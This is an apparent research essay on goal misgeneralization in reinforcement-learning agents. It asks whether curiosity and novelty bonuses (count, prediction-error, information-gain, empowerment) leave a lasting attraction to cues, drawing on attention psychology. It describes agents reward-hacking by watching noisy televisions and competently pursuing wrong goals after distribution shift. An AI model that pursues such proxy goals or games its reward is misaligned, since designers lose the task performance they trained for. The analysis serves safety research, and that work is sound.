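# Learned Salience in Exploring Agents as a Source of Goal Misgeneralization

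## Exploration, salience and goals learned wrongly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a numerical reward for some of the results. No program can try everything, so designers often add a second signal that steers it towards whatever is new or surprising. Animals cannot try everything either, and they come to be attracted to sights and sounds that once accompanied food. Signals like these help a learner while it is exploring, but they might also leave it with a lasting attraction to things nobody meant it to seek, which becomes visible only when circumstances change. That would be one route to what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a system whose training reward was correct competently pursues a wrong goal in a new setting.

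### Learning from reward

In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe reinforcement learning as the problem faced by an agent that "learns behavior through trial-and-error interactions ...". They add that psychologists use the word "reinforcement" somewhat differently, so it may not mean the same thing in studies of rats as in studies of programs.

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The task reward, or extrinsic reward, is the reward the designer attaches to the task itself.

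Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and sooner usually counts for more than later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, defines the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so there is a mild pressure to hurry. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from a given state or action.

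Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of forming that estimate, works from errors of prediction. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and shifts V(s) by a small fraction of δ. If things went better than V(s) implied, the estimate goes up. Because V(s′) appears in the formula, a state can gain value merely by coming before a valuable one. Say a door pays 300 points and the agent always reaches it ten steps after climbing a ladder. With γ = 0.99 the value of the ladder climbs towards 271, although the ladder itself pays nothing. There is nothing pathological about this. It is how the agent learns to head for ladders, and without it the agent could not learn any task with a delayed reward.

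Agents struggle to learn when rewards are rare. Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, is the usual example. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the game's first room in which the agent gets 100 points for fetching a key, 300 for opening a door, and nothing for anything else. If every estimate starts at zero, all rewards and prediction errors are zero until the agent first touches the key, so no estimate changes. An agent that chooses at random between two moves and needs 20 correct choices in a row will succeed about once in a million attempts.

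Hence the curiosity bonus: extra reward for novelty, surprise, learning or control, which gives the agent something to learn from before the task pays. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as the task reward plus a scaled bonus,

r = r_task + η_t r_bonus

where the designer can shrink the scale η_t as training goes on. A bonus is no guarantee of success. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most methods of this type never score a point in Montezuma's Revenge; the method it proposes made headway within 20 million steps, where an older bonus needed 50 million.

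Agents can also explore without a bonus. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tree search, guided by uncertainty, to find high-scoring runs, and then trains a policy on those runs in a separate stage, so the policy never learns from a novelty reward. The search found good runs with about a tenth of the interaction that standard bonus methods needed. If bonuses do turn out to leave agents with unwanted preferences, designers therefore have an alternative, at least in games and simulated robotics.

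### Three senses of salience

"Salience" has at least three meanings in the relevant literatures, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

In vision research, "salience" mostly refers to what stands out to the senses. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, gives the example of a yellow object surrounded by blue. Such an object tends to draw attention even from people who are looking for something else, though researchers still argue about how far a viewer's goals can prevent this. It draws attention because it contrasts with its surroundings, and no history of reward is necessary.

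Learned salience is the pull on attention or approach that something gains through experience. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, measured it separately from physical salience. Eighteen people first spent 1,008 trials finding a red or green circle among circles of other colours. Correct responses to one of the two colours earned five cents on 80 percent of trials and one cent on the rest, and the odds were reversed for the other colour. The same people then did 480 unpaid trials in which they searched for an odd shape and were told to ignore colour. They took 655 milliseconds on average when neither red nor green appeared, 710 when an item had the low-paying colour, and 728 when an item had the high-paying colour.

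The lucrative colour was red for half the participants and green for the other half, so the last 18 milliseconds reflect payment history rather than the colour's appearance. A second group trained similarly for a flat fee. They were no more distracted by a colour they had searched for than by one they had not (634 milliseconds against 632). The effect of payment wore off over several hundred unpaid trials.

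Incentive salience is a narrower concept from the study of motivation and addiction. It is the "wanted" quality that a reward cue acquires. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes cues that work as motivational magnets, to the point where an animal sometimes tries to consume the cue itself. Incentive salience is a separate idea because a cue's pull can change while the learned prediction stays the same.

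*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) models how a cue's appeal can change without relearning. In one example, an animal learns that a cue precedes an intensely salty taste, which it dislikes. If its body then runs short of salt, the cue can become attractive at once, before the animal has tasted salt in its new condition. The model represents the body's present state with a factor κ, and either multiplies the learned value by κ or adds log κ to it. At κ = 1, the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. The salt case needs the additive version, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a negative value into a positive one.

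"Wanting" in this sense is also distinct from pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never ate or drank on their own, yet their faces showed the normal signs of enjoyment when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. In addiction, by contrast, the urge to take a drug can persist for months or years after a person stops, even if the person no longer expects to like it much.

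The comparison with artificial agents needs care, though that last finding is probably what makes it so tempting. A standard reinforcement-learning agent has a value function and a policy, but nothing that corresponds to κ. Its attraction to a cue is just its prediction, or whatever its policy has learned from past predictions. A result that depends on "wanting" differing from prediction therefore has no automatic counterpart in such an agent. Learned salience carries over more easily, because it only requires that experience change what a learner attends to or approaches.

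### What counts as a goal learned wrongly

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. It occurs under distribution shift, when a trained agent faces situations that differ from those in its training. The agent earns little reward because, though it still acts capably, it appears to optimize a different reward. For instance, one of their agents had always found a coin at the far end of a video-game level during training, and it kept running to the far end when the coin was elsewhere.

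An agent that merely acts incompetently in the new setting has a different fault, a failure of capability. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* why the difference matters in practice. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world, improving that model should fix many capability failures. But if the agent's learned goal is wrong, the same improvement may only make it better at planning towards the wrong goal.

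"Appearing to optimize" needs pinning down, because with enough ingenuity one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions in one run. Under the "device" explanation, a fixed rule d maps situations to actions and no goal comes into it. Under the "agent" explanation there is some reward function R, and the behaviour is what one would expect from something good at obtaining R. Each explanation has many versions, so they average over the versions, weighting each by its prior plausibility η:

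p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over the trajectories it produces there. The same method then gives a probability for each candidate goal, given the behaviour.

They checked the definition on a small grid, where each accessible square had a corresponding candidate goal of reaching it. One policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of its trajectory was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable), which gives a probability of 0.9999 that the trajectory came from an agent. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. Its figures were 72 and 69, which gives a probability of 0.07 that it was an agent.

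The calculation is feasible only because the grid is tiny. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down, and that the sums become intractable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, they use a looser standard, naming a plausible wrong goal and checking whether the behaviour fits it.

When should one expect the failure? They give two necessary conditions.

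1. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it will memorize action sequences and simply fall apart in a new setting.
2. There must be a proxy, something that goes along with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it later.

Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they are not sufficient together. The outcome also depends on which goal the learning process favours among those that fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues conjecture that it favours proxies that are easier to learn, either because they involve simpler features or because they are denser, meaning they give feedback more often than the real goal does.

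Their Keys and Chests experiment illustrates density. An agent in a maze earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only displayed its inventory. This behavior suggests learned salience. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of density, and Langosco and colleagues offer density only as one possible reason the agent learned this proxy.

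In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose real reward by pursuing the proxy there. If the best possible return is 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at that policy, which will fail badly if distinguishing levels are common after deployment.

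The theorem shows that this can happen but, by design, does not address what would make it likely. Exploration might be one factor. The theorem concerns how often distinguishing levels occur in training. An agent that rarely visits the revealing part of a level would plausibly face the same shortage even if the designer had supplied plenty of such levels, but the proof does not cover that case.

### From exploration signal to lasting preference

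The hypothesis that learned salience is a source of goal misgeneralization is a chain of four steps.

1. Some signal directs exploration. It may be a curiosity bonus, the pull of a learned cue, or plain visual prominence.
2. What the learner explores shapes what it learns.
3. The things the signal pointed to acquire value of their own.
4. That value goes on guiding behaviour after the signal has gone or the setting has changed.

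For example, a delivery robot might train in a simulated building, where it earns task reward for each parcel it delivers and a bonus for entering rooms it has not seen. New rooms lie behind doors, so the bonus sends the robot through many doors, and much of its experience comes from doorways. The sight of a closed door takes on value through the temporal-difference rule, as the ladder did. The designer then removes the bonus and moves the robot to a building with long corridors and hundreds of doors. If the hypothesis is right, the robot will deliver its parcels slowly because it keeps opening doors.

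The early part of this account is hardly controversial. A bonus is meant to direct exploration, an agent can learn only from the experience it has, and doors acquire value through ordinary temporal-difference learning. It is doubtful, however, that the preference for doors would persist. When a door stops leading to reward, each visit produces a negative prediction error that should lower the door's value, much as the distracting colours lost their effect in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues. The preference can last only if something prevents or slows that correction.

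Ngo and colleagues still give a reason to take the worry seriously. Their working rule is that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward. Whatever triggers a curiosity bonus correlates with reward for as long as the bonus lasts, and early in a task with sparse rewards it may be the only thing that does. This argument is only about likelihood, and few experiments have followed all four steps in a single agent. Keys and Chests, for example, shows a preference that persists after it stops being useful, but only chests gave reward in that experiment, and there was no curiosity bonus.

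### A badly chosen reward or a leftover preference

An engineer who finds the robot opening doors all day should check whether the bonus is still switched on before concluding that the robot learned to value opening doors during training. If the bonus is on, the robot is still earning reward for opening doors, and the fault lies in the choice of reward.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a clean example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display active. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. If the display stays active, pressing buttons produces random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from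 them. Under a bonus for rarely seen observations, every reward-maximizing policy skips the inspection once the scoring period reaches 64 steps, and a bonus for surprising observations has the same result. These policies maximize the reward perfectly, so poor learning or habits from an earlier stage cannot explain the outcome.

Milder distortions occur in ordinary training. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity bonus to agents built on vision-language models. A weight of 0.1 to 0.3 on the bonus helped, but a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent and made its exploration noisy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus may pull trained policies away from the best ones, and that some bonuses never fade on their own in noisy environments. These effects concern agents that are still receiving the bonus.

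If the robot still opens doors after the bonus has ended, the diagnosis changes, because it is now giving up reward to do so. The explanation must lie in what it learned earlier. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something the designer dislikes, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly even on the reward it was trained on.

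In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes treats curiosity as a potential outer alignment failure, in which the reward function doesn't match the designer's intentions. His reason is that a powerful system might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about far more, though he thinks designers could probably turn the drive off in time. He equates goal misgeneralization with inner alignment failure, in which the learned value function doesn't match the reward function.

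This seems right for a drive that is still running, but it leaves open what remains after the switch. Byrnes's account of inner failures allows that something could remain, because it includes errors of credit assignment, where value attaches to the wrong concept. His example is a person who takes a punch from Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa from then on. A robot that credits doors with reward that was for novelty has made a similar mistake. Byrnes also cautions that the outer and inner labels sometimes break down for rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking, which he says include curiosity.

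Goal misgeneralization presupposes a correct training reward, and an agent trained with a bonus did not, strictly speaking, have one while the bonus was active. If the designer faded the bonus out and finished training on task reward alone, it seems fair to call any leftover door-opening goal misgeneralization. If the designer kept the bonus at full strength until training ended, the deployed robot is still doing what it was rewarded for, and "badly chosen reward" describes the problem about as well. Any report of a leftover preference should therefore state when the bonus stopped and how much training followed.

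### Testing for an unintended drive

An unintended drive is a tendency to seek something the designer did not want the agent to seek, which persists after the reward for it has stopped and reduces the agent's task reward. To test for one, an experimenter stops rewarding the thing, makes sure it no longer helps with the task, and places it where pursuing it takes time or resources away from the task. The agent has an unintended drive if it still pursues the thing flexibly, for example by finding a way around obstacles. If it only repeats a fixed sequence of movements, it has a habit, which the device explanation covers.

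Two further checks guard against false alarms. A robot in an unfamiliar building has good reason to look behind a few doors, so its seeking counts as evidence of a wrongly learned goal only if it continues after the layout holds no more useful information. To attribute the behavior specifically to the exploration signal, the experimenter also needs a comparison agent trained the same way but without that signal.

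Psychologists use a similar procedure called outcome devaluation. They make a reward worthless to an animal, often by feeding it until it is full, and then test whether the animal still responds to the cue or performs the action, which it often does. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (2022) cites experiments in which cues for M&Ms, or pictures of cigarettes for smokers, led people to consume more after they had had their fill.

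The experiment by Anderson and colleagues meets much of this standard. The payments had ended, the distraction slowed participants down, and a comparison group had not been paid for each correct answer. But the experiment showed only that the colour drew attention, not that anyone sought it out, and the effect faded within the session. The key-collecting agent did seek out keys and lost time doing so, but keys had never directly earned it any reward, and there was no exploration signal that could have caused the behaviour.

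## Theory: what each curiosity bonus leads an agent to seek

The delivery robot in the earlier example went through doors because its bonus rewarded it for entering rooms it had not seen. Under a different bonus, it might have stood watching the numbers change above a lift, or stayed within reach of a panel of light switches. The bonus determines what is worth approaching during training, and therefore what the agent could later come to value without the designer intending it.

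Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compare 24 such objectives and sort them into three families. Curiosity objectives, in their narrower use of the word, reward errors, uncertainty or progress in the agent's predictions. Entropy objectives reward visits to rarely sampled regions, even if the agent can already predict everything there. Competency objectives reward the ability to produce clearly different outcomes. The families overlap, and some methods combine them.

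### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest bonus depends on N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s:

r_bonus = β / √N(s, a)

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5, and the hundredth 0.1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain where the square root comes from. The confidence interval around an agent's estimate narrows in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is large wherever the estimate is still poor. A bonus of 1/N would be down to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. They cite a proof that bonuses which shrink that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

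A count bonus attracts an agent to rarely visited situations, and the attraction fades slowly. The agent earns a total bonus of 18.6 from its first hundred visits to one place, and the total grows without limit with further visits.

Raw counts are of little use in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Suppose it gives screen x the probability ρ, and then ρ′ after seeing x once more. The pseudo-count is

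N̂(x) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A pseudo-count measures how new a screen is by how much seeing it changes the model. If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus is 0.72. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is about 20 and the bonus is 0.23.

So what counts as novel depends partly on the density model. Bellemare and colleagues tested theirs on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing, as it should be. But it rose slowly during a long period when the chicken never crossed, because screens from that period shared some structure with screens of a crossing. A designer who picks a density model also picks, perhaps without realizing it, which things will look familiar before the agent has tried them.

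A curiosity bonus can draw an agent to the wrong things when they keep looking new. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) contrasts a television that flips between a few preset images with one that shows an endless series of new ones. If the bonus shrinks each time the agent sees the same screen, it soon fades in front of the first television. Every screen on the second is new, so an agent could stay there indefinitely. Counting the agent's positions in the room instead would remove the trap, but the bonus would then ignore everything else that changes.

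### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another approach is to train a model f that predicts the next state, and to pay the agent when the model gets it wrong:

r_bonus = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, derive this bonus from a more general formula, −log p(s′ | s, a), the surprisal of the next state. They note that the bonus favours places where the agent has spent little time or where events are complicated. It can also make outcomes attractive indirectly. Their game-playing agents tended to avoid dying, although nobody had rewarded survival, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

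In a predictable world, this bonus fades as the model learns. But suppose part of the world is a fair coin, with tails as 0 and heads as 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. More generally, *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) shows that with unlimited experience, the surprisal bonus falls only to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, so the bonus stays at one bit per flip.

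In the noisy-television problem, an agent with a prediction-error bonus comes across a screen of static. Since the agent can never learn to predict the static, it maximizes its bonus by continuing to watch. This bonus can be considerable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid in which half the squares show 200 random black-or-white pixels, redrawn at every visit. Even a perfect model would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on those squares.

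Why doesn't the agent learn that static is pointless? Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the expected error into three parts:

total error = noise + bias + variance

Noise comes from randomness in the world. Bias is the gap between the truth and what the model would predict on average. Variance reflects how much the prediction depends on the particular experience the agent has had. A curious agent should look for variance, since more experience would shrink it, but the agent observes only the total error. An error of 0.25 might come from a coin flip or from a room the agent has barely visited, and the bonus is the same in both cases.

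Bias can also make the error persist. If a display follows a fixed rule that is too complicated for the model to represent, the model will keep mispredicting it, as it does with static, even though the display is not random.

One partial remedy is to predict only the features that the agent's actions affect. This can filter out a television that plays static whatever the agent does. It may fail if the agent holds the remote control, because then its button presses cause the noise. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that is itself a source of randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

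Other remedies try to separate the noise from the rest of the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the model to predict how variable each outcome will be, and subtract that from the bonus. For the coin, the model would learn a variance of 0.25, so the bonus would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Jarrett and colleagues give the model a summary of the unpredictable part of the outcome, and reward the agent only for the error that remains. They compare this to a dice game, in which a player who bets on a six can't foresee losing but, knowing the rules, can explain the loss after learning that the die showed a three. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests rewarding changes in the prediction error. The agent then gets a bonus for turning towards the television, nothing more for continuing to watch, and a penalty about as large as the bonus for turning away.

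The same work describes television-watching as reward hacking, meaning that the policy maximizes the reward it was given in a way the designer did not want. This agrees with the earlier diagnosis of the robot whose bonus is still switched on. In this theory, the agent watches the static only because doing so earns the bonus.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take the randomness out of the question the model has to answer. They set up a neural network with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected, and the bonus is its error:

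r_bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but they are always the same for a given observation, so the error falls with practice and stays high for observations unlike those the agent has seen. In a small test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the second network mostly on zeros, with a few examples of another digit mixed in. The more examples of the other digit it saw in training, the smaller its error on new ones.

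The bonus therefore behaves much like a visit count in which each visit also counts toward similar observations. The digit test showed no sign of the second network learning to copy the first perfectly on every input, which would remove the bonus for things the agent had never seen.

The deterministic target should in principle protect this method from noisy televisions, but each screen of static is still a new observation. Jarrett and colleagues explain that if the noise is diffuse enough, the second network may never learn the right answers for it, so the agent may get stuck. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found that trained agents do get stuck this way. It is safer for a designer to assume that any bonus for unfamiliar appearances has a version of the television problem.

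### Information gain

Suppose the robot finds two coins. It knows that the first is fair. It also knows that the second has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both are equally likely. The first flip of either coin therefore carries one bit of surprise, but the robot learns something about the coin only when it flips the second.

Information gain tells the two apart. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write it as

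IG = H(S′ | s, a, D) − E_θ H(S′ | s, a, θ)

where H is entropy, S′ is the next state, D is the agent's experience so far, and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. The first term is the surprise the agent expects. The second is the surprise that would remain if it knew θ. For the fair coin this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the trick coin it is 1 − 0 = 1 on the first flip, and zero on every flip after that.

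This bonus leads an agent to seek what it has not yet learned. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the bonus converges to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. Bellemare and colleagues show that, for the type of density model they consider, information gain is never more than 1/N̂. By the hundredth occurrence, information gain is therefore at most about 0.01, while a count bonus would still be 0.1.

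The weakness of a fading bonus is that it treats all new facts alike, so it can keep an agent occupied with trivia for a long time if the trivia is plentiful. If every door in the robot's building had a different serial number on the back, each number would be new to the robot, and it could keep earning the bonus until it had read them all.

Exact information gain is also infeasible to compute for large neural networks, so designers approximate it. A common method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. When the agent watches a noisy television, the models should settle on the same average prediction, and the disagreement should disappear. But the predictions can also converge before the models have learned much. Furutanpey and Dustdar measured disagreement of only about 10⁻⁷ in their own ensemble and used counts instead.

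Their full reward also subtracts a penalty for the surprise that learning cannot remove. Once the agent has learned how a region works, it has no more information to gain there and only the penalty remains. The reward therefore shifts from favoring the unknown to favoring whatever is most predictable, and never becomes neutral. A reward that only penalizes surprise has a simpler flaw, called the dark-room problem. The agent can do well by finding a place where nothing happens and staying there.

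### Learning progress

Instead of asking what the agent stands to learn, a designer can measure what it has just learned. If e_n is the model's error on some event and e_{n+1} is the error after one more piece of experience, learning progress is

r_bonus = e_n − e_{n+1}

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses the logarithm of the squared error, so halving the squared error earns a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever its initial size. Static earns no bonus on average, because the model is just as wrong after the update as before.

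To measure the earlier error, the method trains a second network to estimate what the model's error would have been, on average, before its latest update. The paper proves that without this averaging, the bonus could be negative even when the agent had learned something. With averaging, and assuming simple Gaussian noise, the bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of information gain.

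A learning-progress bonus draws the agent to whatever it is getting better at predicting. The bonus fades when the agent has mastered something, but also when learning stalls. The agent could therefore neglect a subject that takes a lot of experience before any improvement shows, and pursue a series of easy ones instead, including useless ones. Burda and colleagues observe that bonuses based on improvement tend to require a lot of computation, which helps explain why designers have often settled for cruder signals.

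### Empowerment

Empowerment is about control. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) defines the empowerment of a state s as

C(s) = max_{p(a|s)} E[ ln ( p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ) ]

The ratio compares how likely the next state is given the agent's action with how likely it is when the action is unknown. The average is therefore high when actions clearly affect the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions.

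If the robot stands in an open hall and can reliably move in any of four directions, it can reach four distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4). In a dead end, three of the moves would leave it where it is, so it has only two possible outcomes and its empowerment is 1 bit. If its wheels jam, every action leads to the same state and its empowerment is zero.

*Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns potential influence. The agent calculates how it could affect the world but need not actually affect it, so an empowered robot might wait in the middle of the hall.

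The designer also chooses which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in the formula that specifies these parts. Open spaces are valuable to a robot if the sensor covers its position, and light switches are valuable if the sensor covers the lighting.

Static that plays regardless of the agent's actions provides no empowerment. A television with a remote control and eight clear channels provides 3 bits. The remote control is attractive here because it lets the agent choose the channel, whereas under prediction error it was attractive because it set off noise.

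Unlike the other bonuses, empowerment does not tend to fade with experience. The open hall offers 2 bits on the thousandth visit, just as it did on the first, provided the building stays the same. Ngo and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that policies tend to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. By that rule, positions of control would be among the things an agent is more likely to keep valuing, though this is only an extrapolation from the formula.

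### The alarm environment

A noisy television is an obvious distraction, but the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues shows that a bonus can also favour playing with a display over gathering evidence when the agent already knows exactly how the display works. In this environment, described earlier, the agent makes one permanent choice between playing with the display and inspecting a machine, which reveals whether the machine's alarm will ever ring.

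After this choice, display steps alternate with alarm steps. The agent sees one of four labels at each step. On a display step, an agent that chose to play can pick the digit by pressing a button, and a fair random draw sets the colour. An agent that chose to inspect sees a zero. On an alarm step, both agents see whether the alarm is ringing at that moment.

The count bonus for each label is 1 the first time it appears, then 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. After inspection, the agent sees at most two labels other than zero in its whole life, the answer at the start and the alarm if it rings. Every other label is a zero, which adds less each time, so inspection can earn at most 16.6 over 64 steps. An agent that plays and always presses the same button sees a mixture of zeros and two coloured labels, and is guaranteed at least 19.5 over the same period. Every policy that maximizes the bonus over 64 or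 more steps therefore plays.

The surprise bonus gives an even odder result, since it makes playing the best choice however the designer discounts future rewards. Both choices earn 2 bits at the start. From then on, an agent that is playing earns 1 bit at each display step, for the random colour, while an agent that inspected earns nothing. Inspection also lowers what the agent can earn from the alarm, because the agent already knows part of the answer. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior belief of one half that the alarm never rings, one quarter that it rings on the first alarm step, one eighth on the second, and so on. On the first alarm step, an agent that is playing expects 0.81 bits of surprise, and one that inspected expects only 0.5.

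Empowerment favours play because the agent can use the buttons to set the digit on the display, which is worth 1 bit on each display step. Inspection turns the display off, and the agent has no influence over the alarm either way.

Entropy objectives have a similar problem, as an even smaller example shows. From its starting state, the agent can either take a test, which sends it to one of two other states depending on an unknown fact, or move to one of those two states at random. A reward for visiting states as evenly as possible always leads it to choose the random move.

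Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record from one way of acting could be used to reproduce what another would have seen. An agent that inspected can reproduce what it would have seen by playing. It already has the alarm observations, and it knows how the display works, so it can generate suitable digits and colours itself. The playing agent cannot do the reverse, because however long it goes without hearing the alarm, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. It can do no better than guess which is true, so its worst-case error is 1/2. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, however long it waits.

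### When information gain chooses well

Information gain does better here. For any finite number of steps, or any discounting of later rewards, the policies that maximize it always inspect. It fails to favor inspecting only if the designer sums rewards over unlimited time without discounting. Every policy then earns a total of 2 bits, the agent's entire initial uncertainty, so all policies tie for the maximum, including those that never inspect and can never be sure. A playing agent reaches this total by waiting, since after a long silence the chance of a later alarm is close to zero.

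Some rewards closely related to information gain can favour learning less. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent must learn four unknown bits, which gives 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one after another and never reveals the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities change. Revealing all four bits at once raises the probability of the true possibility from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the combined probability of the others from 15/16 to 0, for a reward of 15/8, or 1.875. Revealing a single bit gives a reward of 1, so without discounting, revealing three in a row gives 3, and the agent gets more reward from the action that teaches it less.

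Ordinary information gain does not have this fault. It pays 4 bits for the full answer and at most 3 for the partial one.

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always rewards a real improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the agent gives each world a nonzero initial probability, and the designer does not discount later rewards. Under these conditions, if some policies can learn everything that any other policy could, those policies, and no others, earn the most reward. The theorem does not cover the alarm example, which has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay.

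They also construct a score that rewards every real improvement, even with infinitely many possible worlds and no initial probabilities, as long as there are finitely many actions and observations. The score directly measures how well an agent's record reproduces what other policies would have seen, but no general algorithm can compute it. Even a perfect score cannot help when learning one thing prevents the agent from learning another. For example, an agent that can read only one of two unknown bits will miss the other whatever its bonus.

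These theorems cover only policies that are exactly optimal for a bonus, which seriously limits what one can conclude from them. A trained network may never find the optimal policy. It may also have inspected the machine in some of its early attempts, in which case its training history contains evidence that its final policy no longer collects. The environment is also artificial, with a single irreversible choice between variety and evidence. Most importantly, the bonus never stops in any of these examples, so an agent that plays for ever is still being rewarded for playing, and the theorems do not show what it would do once the bonus ended.

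## Theory: how a temporary bonus can leave a lasting preference

An agent's behavior after its bonus ends depends on what it learned while the bonus was active and on whether anything later corrects that learning.

### Values that include the bonus

With a curiosity bonus, the agent trains on the sum r_task + η r_bonus, where η is the weight of the bonus. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. Since a return is itself a sum of rewards, it splits in the same way, as Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, spell out:

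Q(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) + η Q_bonus(s, a)

An ordinary agent stores only the total value. If the delivery robot has learned a value of 0.9 for opening a door, all of it might come from parcels, or 0.1 might come from parcels and 0.8 from novelty, and the robot has no record of which. When the designer sets η to zero, the rewards change at once, but the stored value is still 0.9.

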